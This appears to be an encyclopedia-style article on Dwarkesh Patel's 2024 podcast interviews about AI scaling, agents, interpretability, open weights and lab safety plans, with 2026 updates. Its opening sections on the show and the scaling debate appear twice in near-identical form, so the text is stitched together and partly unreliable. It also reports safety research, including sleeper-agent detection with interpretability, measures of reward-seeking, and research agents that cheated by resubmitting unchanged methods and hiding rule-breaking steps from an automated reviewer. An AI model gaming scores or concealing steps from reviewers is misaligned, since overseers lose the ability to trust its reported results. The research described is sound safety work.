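# The Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024: interviews on AI scaling, timelines and the work of AI labs

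## The podcast and the scaling debate at the start of 2024

The Dwarkesh Podcast is an American interview show about artificial intelligence (AI), science and history. Its host, Dwarkesh Patel, moved to the United States from India at age eight and started the show in 2020 while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. During 2024, Patel interviewed people who build, fund, forecast or doubt large AI models. Most of those conversations returned to how far AI would get if developers kept training the same general kind of model with ever more computing power and data.

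### The show and its listeners

The February 2024 interview with Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, lasts about an hour, which is short for the show. The March episode with the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken runs more than three hours, and the June episode with Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, more than four. Each comes with an edited transcript, and *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* also links to the papers the guests mention. In a progress update on the podcast's site that summer, Patel reported spending about two weeks on each guest and releasing an episode every other week. Patel chooses guests based on how much there is to learn from preparing for the interview, and now thinks it is patronising to stop and explain terms for the audience. This makes the interviews valuable to specialists but hard for everyone else to follow.

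What is known about the podcast's audience comes from Patel. His page for advertisers, *Sponsor Dwarkesh Podcast*, gives the results of a June 2024 survey with a little over 660 respondents. About 41% were engineers, 24% researchers and 14.5% chief executives (the groups can overlap), and 45%, or about 300 people, already worked in AI. Respondents found the survey through Patel's Twitter account, so it probably over-represents the keenest followers, and its percentages can't be applied to the whole audience, which Patel put at roughly 570,000 per episode.

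TIME, in *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), also relayed the criticism that podcasts of this type are too friendly to technology leaders and let them ramble. The criticism has some merit, since Patel told Hassabis three times that Google had the best models in the world. But Patel also challenged Hassabis, the head of Google's lab, by asking whether Google was getting less out of its computing power than its rivals.

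### What scaling means

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, developers train the model on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Post-training then turns this model into an assistant. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards the model for answers that people are likely to prefer. Reinforcement learning (RL) more generally rewards outputs that succeed, such as code that passes its tests. In Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Aschenbrenner compares pre-training to a lecture in which the words go by quickly, and RL to working at a practice problem until it makes sense.

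Test-time compute is the computing power a trained model uses to answer a question. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could use a few hundred tokens of reasoning effectively. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that is about three minutes of thought. At that rate, a few million tokens would be months of work, but GPT-4 got stuck long before reaching that many.

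Scaling means improving models by training them with more compute, data and parameters. People in the field count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The reason they trust it is a regularity known as a scaling law: a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls smoothly as compute grows. A simple form is

L(C) = E + A / C^α

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes (the irreducible loss), and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. With α = 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and the next factor of ten removes 11% of what is left. Progress is steady, and each step costs ten times the one before.

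Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so a developer has to decide how to divide a compute budget between the two. The standard rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to raise both by the same factor, so a hundredfold increase in compute means ten times the parameters and ten times the text. The worry about running out of data comes from this growing need for text.

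The law predicts a model's loss, but not whether lower loss brings the abilities customers want, such as reasoning or finishing a day's work. Opinion on that question had shifted back and forth. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the consensus was disappointment when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, a model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. GPT-4 won over many doubters. A lull followed, and by early 2024 GPT-4 was about a year old, other companies had only just caught up with it, and no public model was clearly better.

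### The case for and against

Patel's essay *Will scaling work?* (26 December 2023) presents the dispute over scaling as a conversation between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic.

The Skeptic first argues that there is too little data. The Skeptic estimates that a model able to write a convincing scientific paper would need 10^35 arithmetic operations in training, about nine orders of magnitude more than the largest models of the time. This estimate extrapolates from scaling curves that Patel himself calls handwavy. Under the Chinchilla rule, about half of that growth, or four and a half orders of magnitude, has to come from more training text. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay puts the shortfall in available text at five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. Training on the same text several times and adding images and video both help, but these are one-off gains, and the need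 for data grows exponentially.

The usual proposed solution is for models to generate their own training data. DeepMind's AlphaGo did this for the board game Go, improving by playing against itself. The Skeptic objects that a new line of reasoning, unlike a game of Go, doesn't end in a clear win or loss. The Skeptic also argues that running a language model at every branch of a search through possible thoughts would require an enormous amount of compute, on top of the nine orders of magnitude already needed.

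The Believer argues that the model only needs to succeed sometimes. If it completes a long mathematical proof once in a hundred attempts, training rewards that attempt, the success rate rises to ten in a hundred and then ninety, and the developer moves on to longer proofs. The model can judge its own work imperfectly, as long as it is better at spotting a good answer than at producing one. The Skeptic replies that nobody has shown that RL adds to a model's underlying abilities rather than bringing out what pre-training had already put there.

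By December 2024, this part of the argument had changed the most. That month Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a passage quoted by Willison (2024) that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But he held that the methods behind OpenAI's o3 model meant scaling was continuing, if one also counted the compute a model uses after training. His argument suggests that the Skeptic was too quick to treat the supply of text as the limit on all progress, though it doesn't settle whether RL creates abilities or uncovers them.

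The two characters also disagree about whether scaling had worked so far. The Believer cites steady benchmark gains over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and OpenAI's success in predicting GPT-4's performance from models trained with around a ten-thousandth of its compute. The Skeptic argues that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, rewards memory with questions such as who was president when Bill Clinton was born. The Skeptic also cites low scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems by itself. GPT-4 scored 1.7% and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 4.8%. The Skeptic points out that models that could name Tom Cruise's mother couldn't identify her son, and that Google's Gemini Ultra performed about as well as GPT-4 despite using an estimated five times the compute.

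The Believer explains Gemini by saying that Google had not caught up with OpenAI's methods. On cost, the Believer argues that GPT-4 was only about a hundredfold scale-up of GPT-3, and that scaling up by another factor of 10,000 would still cost less than 1% of world GDP. By comparison, British railway investment reached 7% of national GDP in 1847.

The underlying disagreement is about what a model learns from prediction. The Believer argues that to predict the next paragraph of a physics textbook well, a model has to absorb the physics, because the physics is the shortest summary of the book. The Skeptic grants that intelligence includes the ability to compress, but points out that the training process did the compressing, and having the result is different from being able to produce it. The Skeptic compares this to Einstein, who is no more intelligent with the theory of relativity than without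 it. I would not expect benchmark scores to settle this, since both positions are compatible with almost any score.

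## The podcast and the scaling debate at the start of 2024

The Dwarkesh Podcast is an American interview show about artificial intelligence (AI), science and history. Its host, Dwarkesh Patel, came to the United States from India at age eight and started the show in 2020 while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. During 2024 Patel interviewed people who build, fund, forecast or doubt large AI models. Most of those conversations returned to how far AI would get if developers kept training the same general kind of model with ever more computing power and data.

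### The show and its listeners

The February 2024 interview with Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, lasts about an hour, which is short for the show. The March episode with the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken runs past three hours, and the June episode with Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, runs past four. Each comes with an edited transcript, and *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* also includes links to the papers the guests mention. In a progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that summer, Patel reported spending about two weeks on each guest and releasing an episode every other week. Patel chooses guests by how much he would learn from preparing for the interview. He had also come to think that stopping to explain terms for the audience is patronising, so newcomers can find the episodes hard to follow.

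The evidence about the audience comes from Patel, whose page for advertisers, *Sponsor Dwarkesh Podcast*, gives the results of a June 2024 survey with a little over 660 respondents. About 41% were engineers, 24% researchers and 14.5% chief executives (the groups can overlap), and 45%, or about 300 people, already worked in AI. Respondents found the survey through Patel's Twitter account, so it probably over-counts the keenest followers, and its percentages are a poor guide to the whole audience, which Patel put at roughly 570,000 per episode.

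TIME, in *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), relayed the criticism that podcasts of this type are too friendly to technology leaders and let them ramble. The criticism has some merit, since Patel told Hassabis three times that Google had the best model or models in the world. But Patel also asked him a tough question for the head of the lab, about the perception that Google got less out of its computing power than its rivals did.

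### What scaling means

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model processes a vast amount of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers that people are likely to prefer. More generally, reinforcement learning (RL) rewards any output that succeeds, such as code that passes its tests. Aschenbrenner, in Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, compares pre-training to a lecture in which the words fly past, and RL to working at a practice problem until it clicks.

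Test-time compute is the computing power a trained model uses to answer a question. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that is about three minutes of thought. A few million tokens would be months of work, but GPT-4 stopped making progress long before that.

Scaling means improving models by training them with more compute, data and parameters. People in the field count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. They trust it because of a regularity they call a scaling law: a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls smoothly as compute grows. A simple form is

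L(C) = E + A / C^α

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes (the irreducible loss), and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. With α = 0.05, a purely illustrative value, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and the next factor of ten removes 11% of what is left. Progress is steady, and each step costs ten times the one before.

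Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so a developer has to divide a compute budget between them. The standard rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to raise both by the same factor, so a hundredfold increase in compute means ten times the parameters and ten times the text. This growing need for text is why people worried about running out of data.

The scaling law predicts a model's loss, but it doesn't predict whether lower loss will bring the abilities buyers want, such as reasoning or finishing a day's work. Opinion on that question had shifted back and forth. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the consensus was disappointment when OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020, a model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. GPT-4 made scaling much harder to dismiss. But by early 2024 GPT-4 was about a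 year old, other companies had only just caught up with it, and no public model was clearly better.

### The case for and against

The essay *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 26 December 2023) presents the dispute as a conversation between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic.

The Skeptic first argues that there is too little data. Extrapolating from admittedly rough scaling curves, the Skeptic estimates that training a model to write a convincing scientific paper would take 10^35 arithmetic operations, about nine orders of magnitude more than the largest models of the time used. By the Chinchilla rule, about half of that growth, four and a half orders of magnitude, has to come from data. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay puts the shortfall in available text at five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. Training on the same text several times helps, as does adding images and video,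 but these are one-off gains, while the need for data grows exponentially.

The usual proposed solution is for models to generate their own training data, much as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. The Skeptic objects that a new line of reasoning has no clear result to judge it by, such as a win or a loss in Go. The Skeptic adds that running a language model at every branch of a search through possible thoughts would take an enormous amount of compute, on top of the nine orders of magnitude already needed.

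The Believer argues that the model only needs to succeed sometimes. If it completes a long mathematical proof once in a hundred attempts, training rewards that attempt, the success rate rises to ten in a hundred and then ninety, and the developer moves on to longer proofs. The model can judge its own work imperfectly, as long as it is better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one. The Skeptic replies that nobody had shown that RL adds to a model's underlying abilities rather than bringing out those it gained in pre-training.

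This part of the argument had changed a good deal by December 2024, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, conceded that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had (quoted in Willison, 2024). But Clark held that the methods behind OpenAI's o3 model meant scaling was continuing, provided one also counted the compute a model uses after training. This suggests that the Skeptic was too quick to treat the supply of text as the limit on everything, though it leaves open whether RL creates abilities or uncovers them.

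The two characters also disagree about whether scaling had worked so far. The Believer cites steady gains over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and OpenAI's success in predicting GPT-4's performance from models trained with around a ten-thousandth of its compute. The Skeptic objects that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, includes questions that reward memory, such as who was president when Bill Clinton was born. The Skeptic also cites SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems by itself, and on which GPT-4 scored 1.7% and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 4.8%. Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with an estimated five times GPT-4's compute, scored about the same as GPT-4 on the standard tests.

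The Believer attributes the Gemini result to Google's methods, which had not caught up with OpenAI's. GPT-4 was only about a hundredfold scale-up of GPT-3, and scaling up by a further factor of 10,000 would still cost less than 1% of world GDP. By comparison, British railway investment reached 7% of the country's GDP in 1847.

The underlying disagreement is about what a model learns from prediction. The Believer argues that a model has to learn physics to predict the next paragraph of a physics textbook well, because the most efficient compression of the book is an understanding of what it explains. The Skeptic agrees that intelligence includes the ability to compress, but points out that the training process did the compressing, and that having the result is different from being able to produce it. Benchmark scores are unlikely to settle this, since almost any score is consistent with both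 positions.

Patel gave 70% odds that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040, and 30% odds that the Skeptic was right and language models were a dead end. Later events led Patel to revisit these odds. In the essay, AGI means AI that can automate most cognitive labour, including AI research. The two outcomes don't cover every possibility, since they leave out language models reaching AGI in 2045 or an entirely different kind of system reaching it in 2035. The 70% is also a weaker endorsement of scaling than it looks, because it allows for any amount of algorithmic progress.

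### Hassabis in February 2024

Patel's interview with Hassabis came out on 28 February 2024. In the transcript, *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis treated whether scaling would hit a wall as an open empirical question, to be answered by pushing it as hard as possible. He was surprised by how far it had already gone. Five years earlier, he would have guessed that models needed another breakthrough before they could form abstract concepts, but they seemed to have learned these implicitly. Google DeepMind was still hedging, with roughly half its effort on scaling and half on inventing new architectures and algorithms.

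Hassabis most wanted to add planning in the style of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that mastered chess and Go by playing itself. AlphaZero's neural network estimates which moves are promising, and a search then explores their consequences before the program picks one. Hassabis proposed giving the language model the network's role, as a model of how the world works, and building the search on top. A program with a better model of the game needs less searching. By Hassabis's rough figures, a traditional chess engine looks at millions of possibilities for each move, AlphaZero at tens of thousands of positions and a human grandmaster at a few hundred moves.

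Patel put both of the Skeptic's objections to Hassabis: the amount of compute that search requires and the lack of a win condition. Hassabis answered the first by pointing to better hardware and to this same trade-off. His answer to the second was weaker. He said that specifying a goal can be much harder for real-world problems than for games, though in science there is usually some way to do it. He also thought a system could in principle learn everything by RL, without human text, but saw no sense in discarding what people had already written. He expected large models to be part of the first AGI but probably not enough by themselves.

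Discussing how fast to scale Gemini, Hassabis said a lab should attempt at most about one order of magnitude per generation. One reason is that only so much hardware fits in one data centre, and splitting a training run across several is difficult. Training settings also have to change as models grow, and predictions across several orders of magnitude sometimes fail, so engineers need results from intermediate sizes to correct them. When Patel brought up OpenAI's long-range prediction for GPT-4, Hassabis replied that loss is often predictable but the abilities people care about don't always follow it. At one order of magnitude per generation, the Skeptic's nine orders of magnitude would take nine generations of models if better algorithms contributed nothing.

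Hassabis told Patel that the first Gemini used about the same compute as the rumoured figure for GPT-4, or slightly more. If so, the essay's Skeptic was wrong to estimate that it used five times as much, and a believer in scaling would expect Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 to get similar scores, as they did. Hassabis had an interest in the answer, since the question was whether his lab was inefficient, and he did not claim to know GPT-4's true figure.

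Patel mentioned that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had named 2028 as the year for AGI. Hassabis declined to give a year. He recalled that in 2010 DeepMind's founders had thought of AGI as a 20-year project, which implies a date of about 2030, and said it was on track. He also said he would not be surprised by "AGI-like systems" within a decade, meaning before 2034.

In October 2026, Hassabis gave the *Wall Street Journal* a more exact forecast for AGI of two to three years, down from three to five in June, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. That means late 2028 to late 2029, earlier than the decade he allowed in 2024 but close to the original 20-year plan. The comparison with 2024 is loose because he didn't define AGI in that answer. In 2026 he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, as Kanchwala reports in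 *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) that he had stepped down as chief executive in August to become Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

Most of the safety measures Hassabis described in 2024 had yet to be built. He wanted tests for whether a model deceives its users or can copy its own code out of the lab, and secure simulated environments, or sandboxes, for testing models. He also hoped for narrow AI tools that would help scientists analyse what a more general system was doing. He wanted to rule out deception first, because a model that honestly reports its reasoning can help people check its other traits. He expected labs to want machines cut off from outside networks within three to five years, to protect model parameters from theft.

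Patel asked Hassabis what thresholds would have to be met for him to be comfortable developing a model that might rapidly improve itself. Hassabis said researchers didn't yet understand the systems well enough to list them. He was more definite about when to stop, saying that a lab should ideally pause and find out why if a model showed a capability its developers had told it they did not want, and lied about it. He also promised that Google DeepMind would publish its safety policies during the year. In a separate 2024 episode, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

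### Where the questions came from

In the notes to the March episode, Patel credits his friends Douglas and Bricken with a surprising share of what he knows about the field. In June he called Aschenbrenner, another friend, the third and probably most significant member of the same "triumvirate", and described dinners at which he, Aschenbrenner, Douglas and a couple of others worked out what to ask upcoming guests. One of those guests was John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. When Aschenbrenner explained on air how a model might learn as a student does, by working through problems and failing, Patel said listeners had already heard the idea in a question to Schulman.

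When Aschenbrenner, Douglas and one of Patel's questions all support the same view, they may reflect a single shared opinion, so agreement between these episodes is not independent evidence. The ties also predate the interviews. Douglas commented on *Will scaling work?* before Patel published it, and Patel then raised the essay's objections in his questions to Hassabis. Hassabis was not one of the dinner companions Patel named, which makes his answers more useful as a check, but Douglas worked on Gemini in Hassabis's lab. This overlap affects the guests' forecasts most and has the least effect on first-hand reports about their own work, such as how much compute a model took.

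## March to May 2024: researchers and executives describe their work and plans

On 28 March 2024, Patel published a conversation with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. Douglas worked at Google, mostly on making Gemini run efficiently. Bricken worked at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

### Why agents kept failing

AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had disappointed people. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, Patel suggested that models couldn't keep working on a task for hours or weeks. He asked whether longer context windows, which let a model take more text into account at once, would help.

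Douglas didn't think memory was the problem. Google's newest Gemini model could already take in a million tokens, enough to learn an obscure human language from material in its context. He blamed reliability instead. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole task, an agent finishes n steps with probability

p^n

Douglas expected agents to arrive rather suddenly, after a small improvement in the underlying model, because a small gain in the reliability of each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long task. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds only 35% of the time. Raising the rate to 99% per step lets the agent finish the same task 90% of the time. For a hundred-step task, 99% per step gives only a 37% chance of success, and the agent needs 99.9% per step to get back to 90%. Engineers call these levels of reliability "nines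 of reliability".

Patel objected that this is what makes long tasks difficult, and Douglas agreed. They still differed on the remedy. More memory does little for an agent that gets one step in ten wrong. The formula also assumes that an agent never corrects a mistake. If it catches and fixes half of its failed steps, 90% reliability becomes 95%, and the ten-step task succeeds 60% of the time. If it fixes nine in ten, reliability rises to 99%.

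Douglas complained that hardly anyone was measuring how well models handled longer tasks. Most tests posed a single problem, and even SWE-bench tasks took less than an hour. He wanted success rates for work lasting minutes, hours and days, which he thought would reveal more about automation than MMLU scores.

### Compute and taste

Patel asked whether a thousand copies of his guests would set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and so improves itself ever faster. Douglas expected AI to take over much of his software engineering within a couple of years, but he said Gemini was limited more by compute for experiments and by taste, meaning good judgement about which ideas to pursue when the evidence is poor. Researchers test their long lists of ideas on small models, and some changes that help a small model hurt a large one. If engineering were the main limit, Douglas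 argued, Google could simply assign thousands more of its engineers to Gemini. Bricken said his own team, by contrast, badly wanted more engineers.

Douglas guessed that the Gemini programme would go maybe five times faster with ten times the compute. Patel called that an elasticity of 0.5. Elasticity usually means the logarithm of the speed-up divided by the logarithm of the increase in compute, which here is log 5 / log 10, or about 0.7. An elasticity of 0.5 would make research only about 3.2 times faster. Douglas's figure was an offhand guess, and it describes giving the same staff more compute, whereas an intelligence explosion starts with many more researchers sharing the same compute.

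Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described that case in his second interview on the show, in 2025 (Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg*). Meta's advertising team already had more good ideas than it had the compute or groups of users to test. An AI that proposed more ideas would not help until its ideas were better than the best ones already waiting to be tested.

Whether humans still have an advantage in research taste depends on which part of it is measured. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured experiment design. It gave models and human experts the same research problems, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments each described for up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. A model's score is the compute the best human attempt needed to reach a given result, divided by the compute the model needed. This puts Douglas's two limits, taste and compute, on one scale, since a researcher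 with twice the taste needs half the chip time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. However, the tasks gave quick feedback, and the participants did not choose the problems.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set Claude agents to reduce ten faults, such as deception, in small open models under the same conditions. They compared the agents' training methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The best agent method beat the human ideas on all seven faults for which people had submitted any, and starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 methods. Trying so many methods also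 let the agents succeed without much research taste, and it was practical because each attempt took about half an hour of training and was graded by a benchmark.

Models do much worse without a benchmark. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers, and most models were close to chance. The margin of error is about ten points per model, which is too wide to rank the models. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion from people or models.

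*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a blinded study in which experts rated AI proposals that departed from the field's later choices as less feasible than human papers that also departed from them. This counts against the possibility that models may have spotted good projects the field overlooked. Douglas's claim about taste therefore holds up well for choosing what to work on, but it has weakened a lot for designing experiments once someone has chosen the problem and a way to score the results.

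### Bricken on reading a model's mind

Bricken's work starts from the fact that single neurons in a language model make little sense. One neuron may respond to Chinese text, fish, trees and the full stops in web addresses. His team's explanation is superposition: the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and the patterns overlap. To separate them, researchers record the network's activity x and fit a much longer list of directions d₁, d₂, and so on, such that

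x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

with a penalty that keeps most of the f values at zero for any one input. This is dictionary learning. The directions, called features, tend to have a recognisable meaning each.

Bricken hoped this would let people check a model without relying on what it writes. If an AI submitted a million lines of code, a reviewer could look for activity in features that correspond to deception or malice. His team was trying the method on "sleeper agents", models Anthropic had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. Nobody yet knew whether the method could find the trigger before the model misbehaved. He had less faith in chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. In some experiments, researchers had garbled that reasoning and the model still gave the right answer.

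Patel worried that a network might have several circuits for deception, and that nobody would be able to label the features of a system smarter than people. Bricken gave an example of the second problem. His team had found three features for Base64, a way of encoding data as text, but could not explain the third until a colleague who knew Base64 very well saw that it marked strings that decode into ordinary characters. Bricken proposed having models label the features, disabling parts of the network one at a time until the backup circuits show up, and treating any feature that fires for the first time as a warning sign. None of this amounted to a working safety check, and he said it kept him up at night that capabilities were growing so fast while understanding stayed so poor.

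### Zuckerberg on giving Llama away

On 18 April 2024 Meta released two versions of its Llama 3 model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A version with 405 billion was still in training. Meta published the weights, the learned parameters, so anyone could download and modify the models. Zuckerberg explained why Meta did this in an interview published the same day (Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg*).

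Part of the case was commercial. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI, perhaps a hundred billion or more, so if outsiders found a way to run the models 10% more cheaply, Meta would save billions. It had done something similar with its server and data centre designs, which the industry adopted as standard, so volumes rose and prices fell. Zuckerberg also resented Apple and Google for blocking features Meta wanted to put in its phone apps, and he didn't want a few AI companies to have that kind of power over Meta.

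Zuckerberg also thought that one institution with a far stronger AI than everyone else's could be as dangerous as AI in everybody's hands. He compared a very capable AI to a hacker from a year or two in the future, who knows every security hole that people will find in the meantime and can break into almost anything. Fixes for security holes in open-source software spread widely, and he expected widely available AI to keep attackers in check in the same way.

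Patel asked how that would stop someone with a bioweapon. The argument needs defenders who can patch as fast as attackers attack, and nobody can make people immune to a bioweapon overnight. Zuckerberg conceded that he didn't know whether everything works like software security, and suggested keeping certain knowledge out of the training data. Patel had already objected that anyone who has the weights can train the refusals out of a model and train dangerous knowledge in. Zuckerberg accepted that some people would try to strip out the protections.

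Zuckerberg had not promised to release every model. He said Meta would hold one back if its abilities changed in kind and Meta couldn't mitigate the harm, but he wouldn't say in advance what such a change might be. Asked about a model that cost $10 billion, he said Meta would release it as long as doing so helped Meta, but that the decision would be harder if the model itself became the product. Patel wished Meta would write down its limits, as other labs had. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, but said Meta was concentrating on present harms such as fraud and violence. A written limit matters more for open weights than for a chatbot, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

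By the 2025 interview Meta had released the first two Llama 4 models, and Patel suggested to Zuckerberg that closed models were increasing their lead. Llama 4 Maverick ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Zuckerberg replied that such rankings are easy to game, and that his team had found it fairly easy to tune a version of Maverick that would come near the top. He said Meta was building for speed and low cost, and that its reasoning model, which would use more test-time compute on hard problems, was still to come. The benchmark he trusted was how much people valued Meta's own assistant. Patel pointed out that outsiders can't use that to compare it with other models.

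Meta's policy hadn't changed, but Zuckerberg now had to explain competition from other open models, including those from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. DeepSeek's licence had far fewer conditions than Llama's, which requires companies with more than 700 million users to negotiate with Meta. Zuckerberg was glad that open models had multiplied, but he worried that a model with ties to a foreign government might put security holes in the code it writes. He also suspected that some rivals published weights only because Meta did, and would stop if Meta stopped. His example was Google's Android, which began open and has become steadily more closed. Meta might also stop publishing weights, since Zuckerberg had said a year earlier that openness had to pay.

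### Schulman on longer tasks

John Schulman, who led post-training at OpenAI, came on the show on 15 May 2024 and proposed a remedy for the unreliable agents that Douglas had described. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, he expected that within a year or two a model would take high-level instructions for a whole coding project, write the files, test them and fix errors. Most training data at the time covered single steps. OpenAI would train models on entire projects, using RL among other methods, and reward either the finished product or each step. This training requires a model that already succeeds some of the time, as Bricken had mentioned in March. The Believer's case in Patel's essay depends on the same condition.

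Schulman also expected better models to recover from their errors and to need few examples to learn how. An early version of ChatGPT used to claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. He recalled that around 30 training examples taught it to admit what it couldn't do, including in cases the examples didn't cover.

Patel asked whether each jump in task length, from an hour to a week to a month, would require ten times more compute. Schulman thought longer tasks would need more compute but doubted there would be a neat scaling law. He reasoned that people seem to use the same mental processes to plan for next month and for ten years ahead, so a model might cross some threshold and suddenly handle much longer tasks. He didn't think this would be enough for a fully human-level colleague. The model might still lack taste or the ability to deal with ambiguity, and he admitted he couldn't say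 exactly what else.

The coding forecast came true, at least in settings like the one Chen and colleagues built. Their agents worked for up to 48 hours, reading papers, writing training code, running it and trying again. Each attempt began in a fresh session, with the agent relying on a file of notes about what it had tried rather than continuing one long stretch of coherent thought. Schulman had told Patel that models lacked a sort of medium-term memory, something between large-scale training and the context window. The notes file partly serves as that memory, without any new learning in the model.

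### What to do if AGI comes early

Schulman never gave a dated plan for AGI, although the episode's title refers to a "plan for 2027 AGI". The discussion began when Patel asked him to suppose that there were no other bottlenecks and that AGI, meaning a model as good as a human colleague, arrived the next year. Schulman didn't expect that, though he said it "could be two or three years". At the end, Patel asked for his median estimate of when AI would replace him in his job, and he said "maybe five years", which would be 2029.

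Schulman said OpenAI might want to slow down if AGI came much sooner than expected. It might not train the next, smarter model, or might train it in a properly isolated environment, and it might limit how widely it deployed its existing model. Patel pointed out that other companies would soon have the same capabilities. Schulman replied that the labs would then have to agree on limits, or each would compromise on safety to stay ahead. Patel asked what they would be waiting for during a pause. Schulman said, "I don't have a good answer to that."

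Schulman thought an agreement to pause was feasible because only a few organisations can afford to train the largest models, but he wasn't sure how long it would last. His answer was honest but worrying, because without a condition for ending a pause, the most impatient company will end it. The precautions he described were also slight for the situation. Isolating a dangerous model during training is about the least a lab could do, and he suggested it only with a "maybe". OpenAI put him in charge of its alignment work the same month.

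Schulman hoped that labs would release a series of slightly better models instead of pausing, improve safety with each one, and slow down if something began to look frightening. This plan depends on gradual progress, and he had just said that the ability to do long tasks might arrive abruptly. For a sudden jump in ability, he wanted several layers of protection: tests harsher than real use, a model that behaves well and resists misuse, and close monitoring after release.

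Patel raised a similar problem about companies, since firms run entirely by AI could outcompete firms that keep people in charge. Schulman answered that governments would then have to require human oversight, and that either every country or every model provider would have to go along. He also thought AI-run firms might look better in the short term and then fail badly in unusual situations, which would give owners a practical reason to keep people involved.

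Schulman was relaxed about the training methods of the time. He said RLHF felt "very safe" because the model is only trying to write a message that a person will approve of and isn't concerned with anything else in the world. He cautioned that models that use tools over many steps might do strange things on the way to a good result, but he found it hard to see why a model would try to take over the world to write an app. He was more worried about open-ended instructions such as "make money".

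Approval is a flawed goal for a model because the grader and the user can want different things. If a model starts writing code in a style it has learned its grader likes, it may be seeking the reward, or it may have concluded that users like the style too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. Researchers train the model on synthetic documents that give it contrasting beliefs, so that pleasing the grader and serving the user call for different behaviour, and then observe which it does. Schulman found it reassuring that a model trained with RLHF cares only about approval, but such a model would neglect the user whenever it believed the grader rewarded something else.

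Agents have also misbehaved on well-specified tasks. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a precise goal and explicit rules, and caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck, and some hid a rule-breaking step so that an automated reviewer would let it through. This is far less serious than taking over the world to finish an app, but it is the sort of behaviour Schulman's caveat was about. The researchers caught it because they had put monitors in place.

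## Forecasts from computing power: Aschenbrenner in June, Dylan Patel in October

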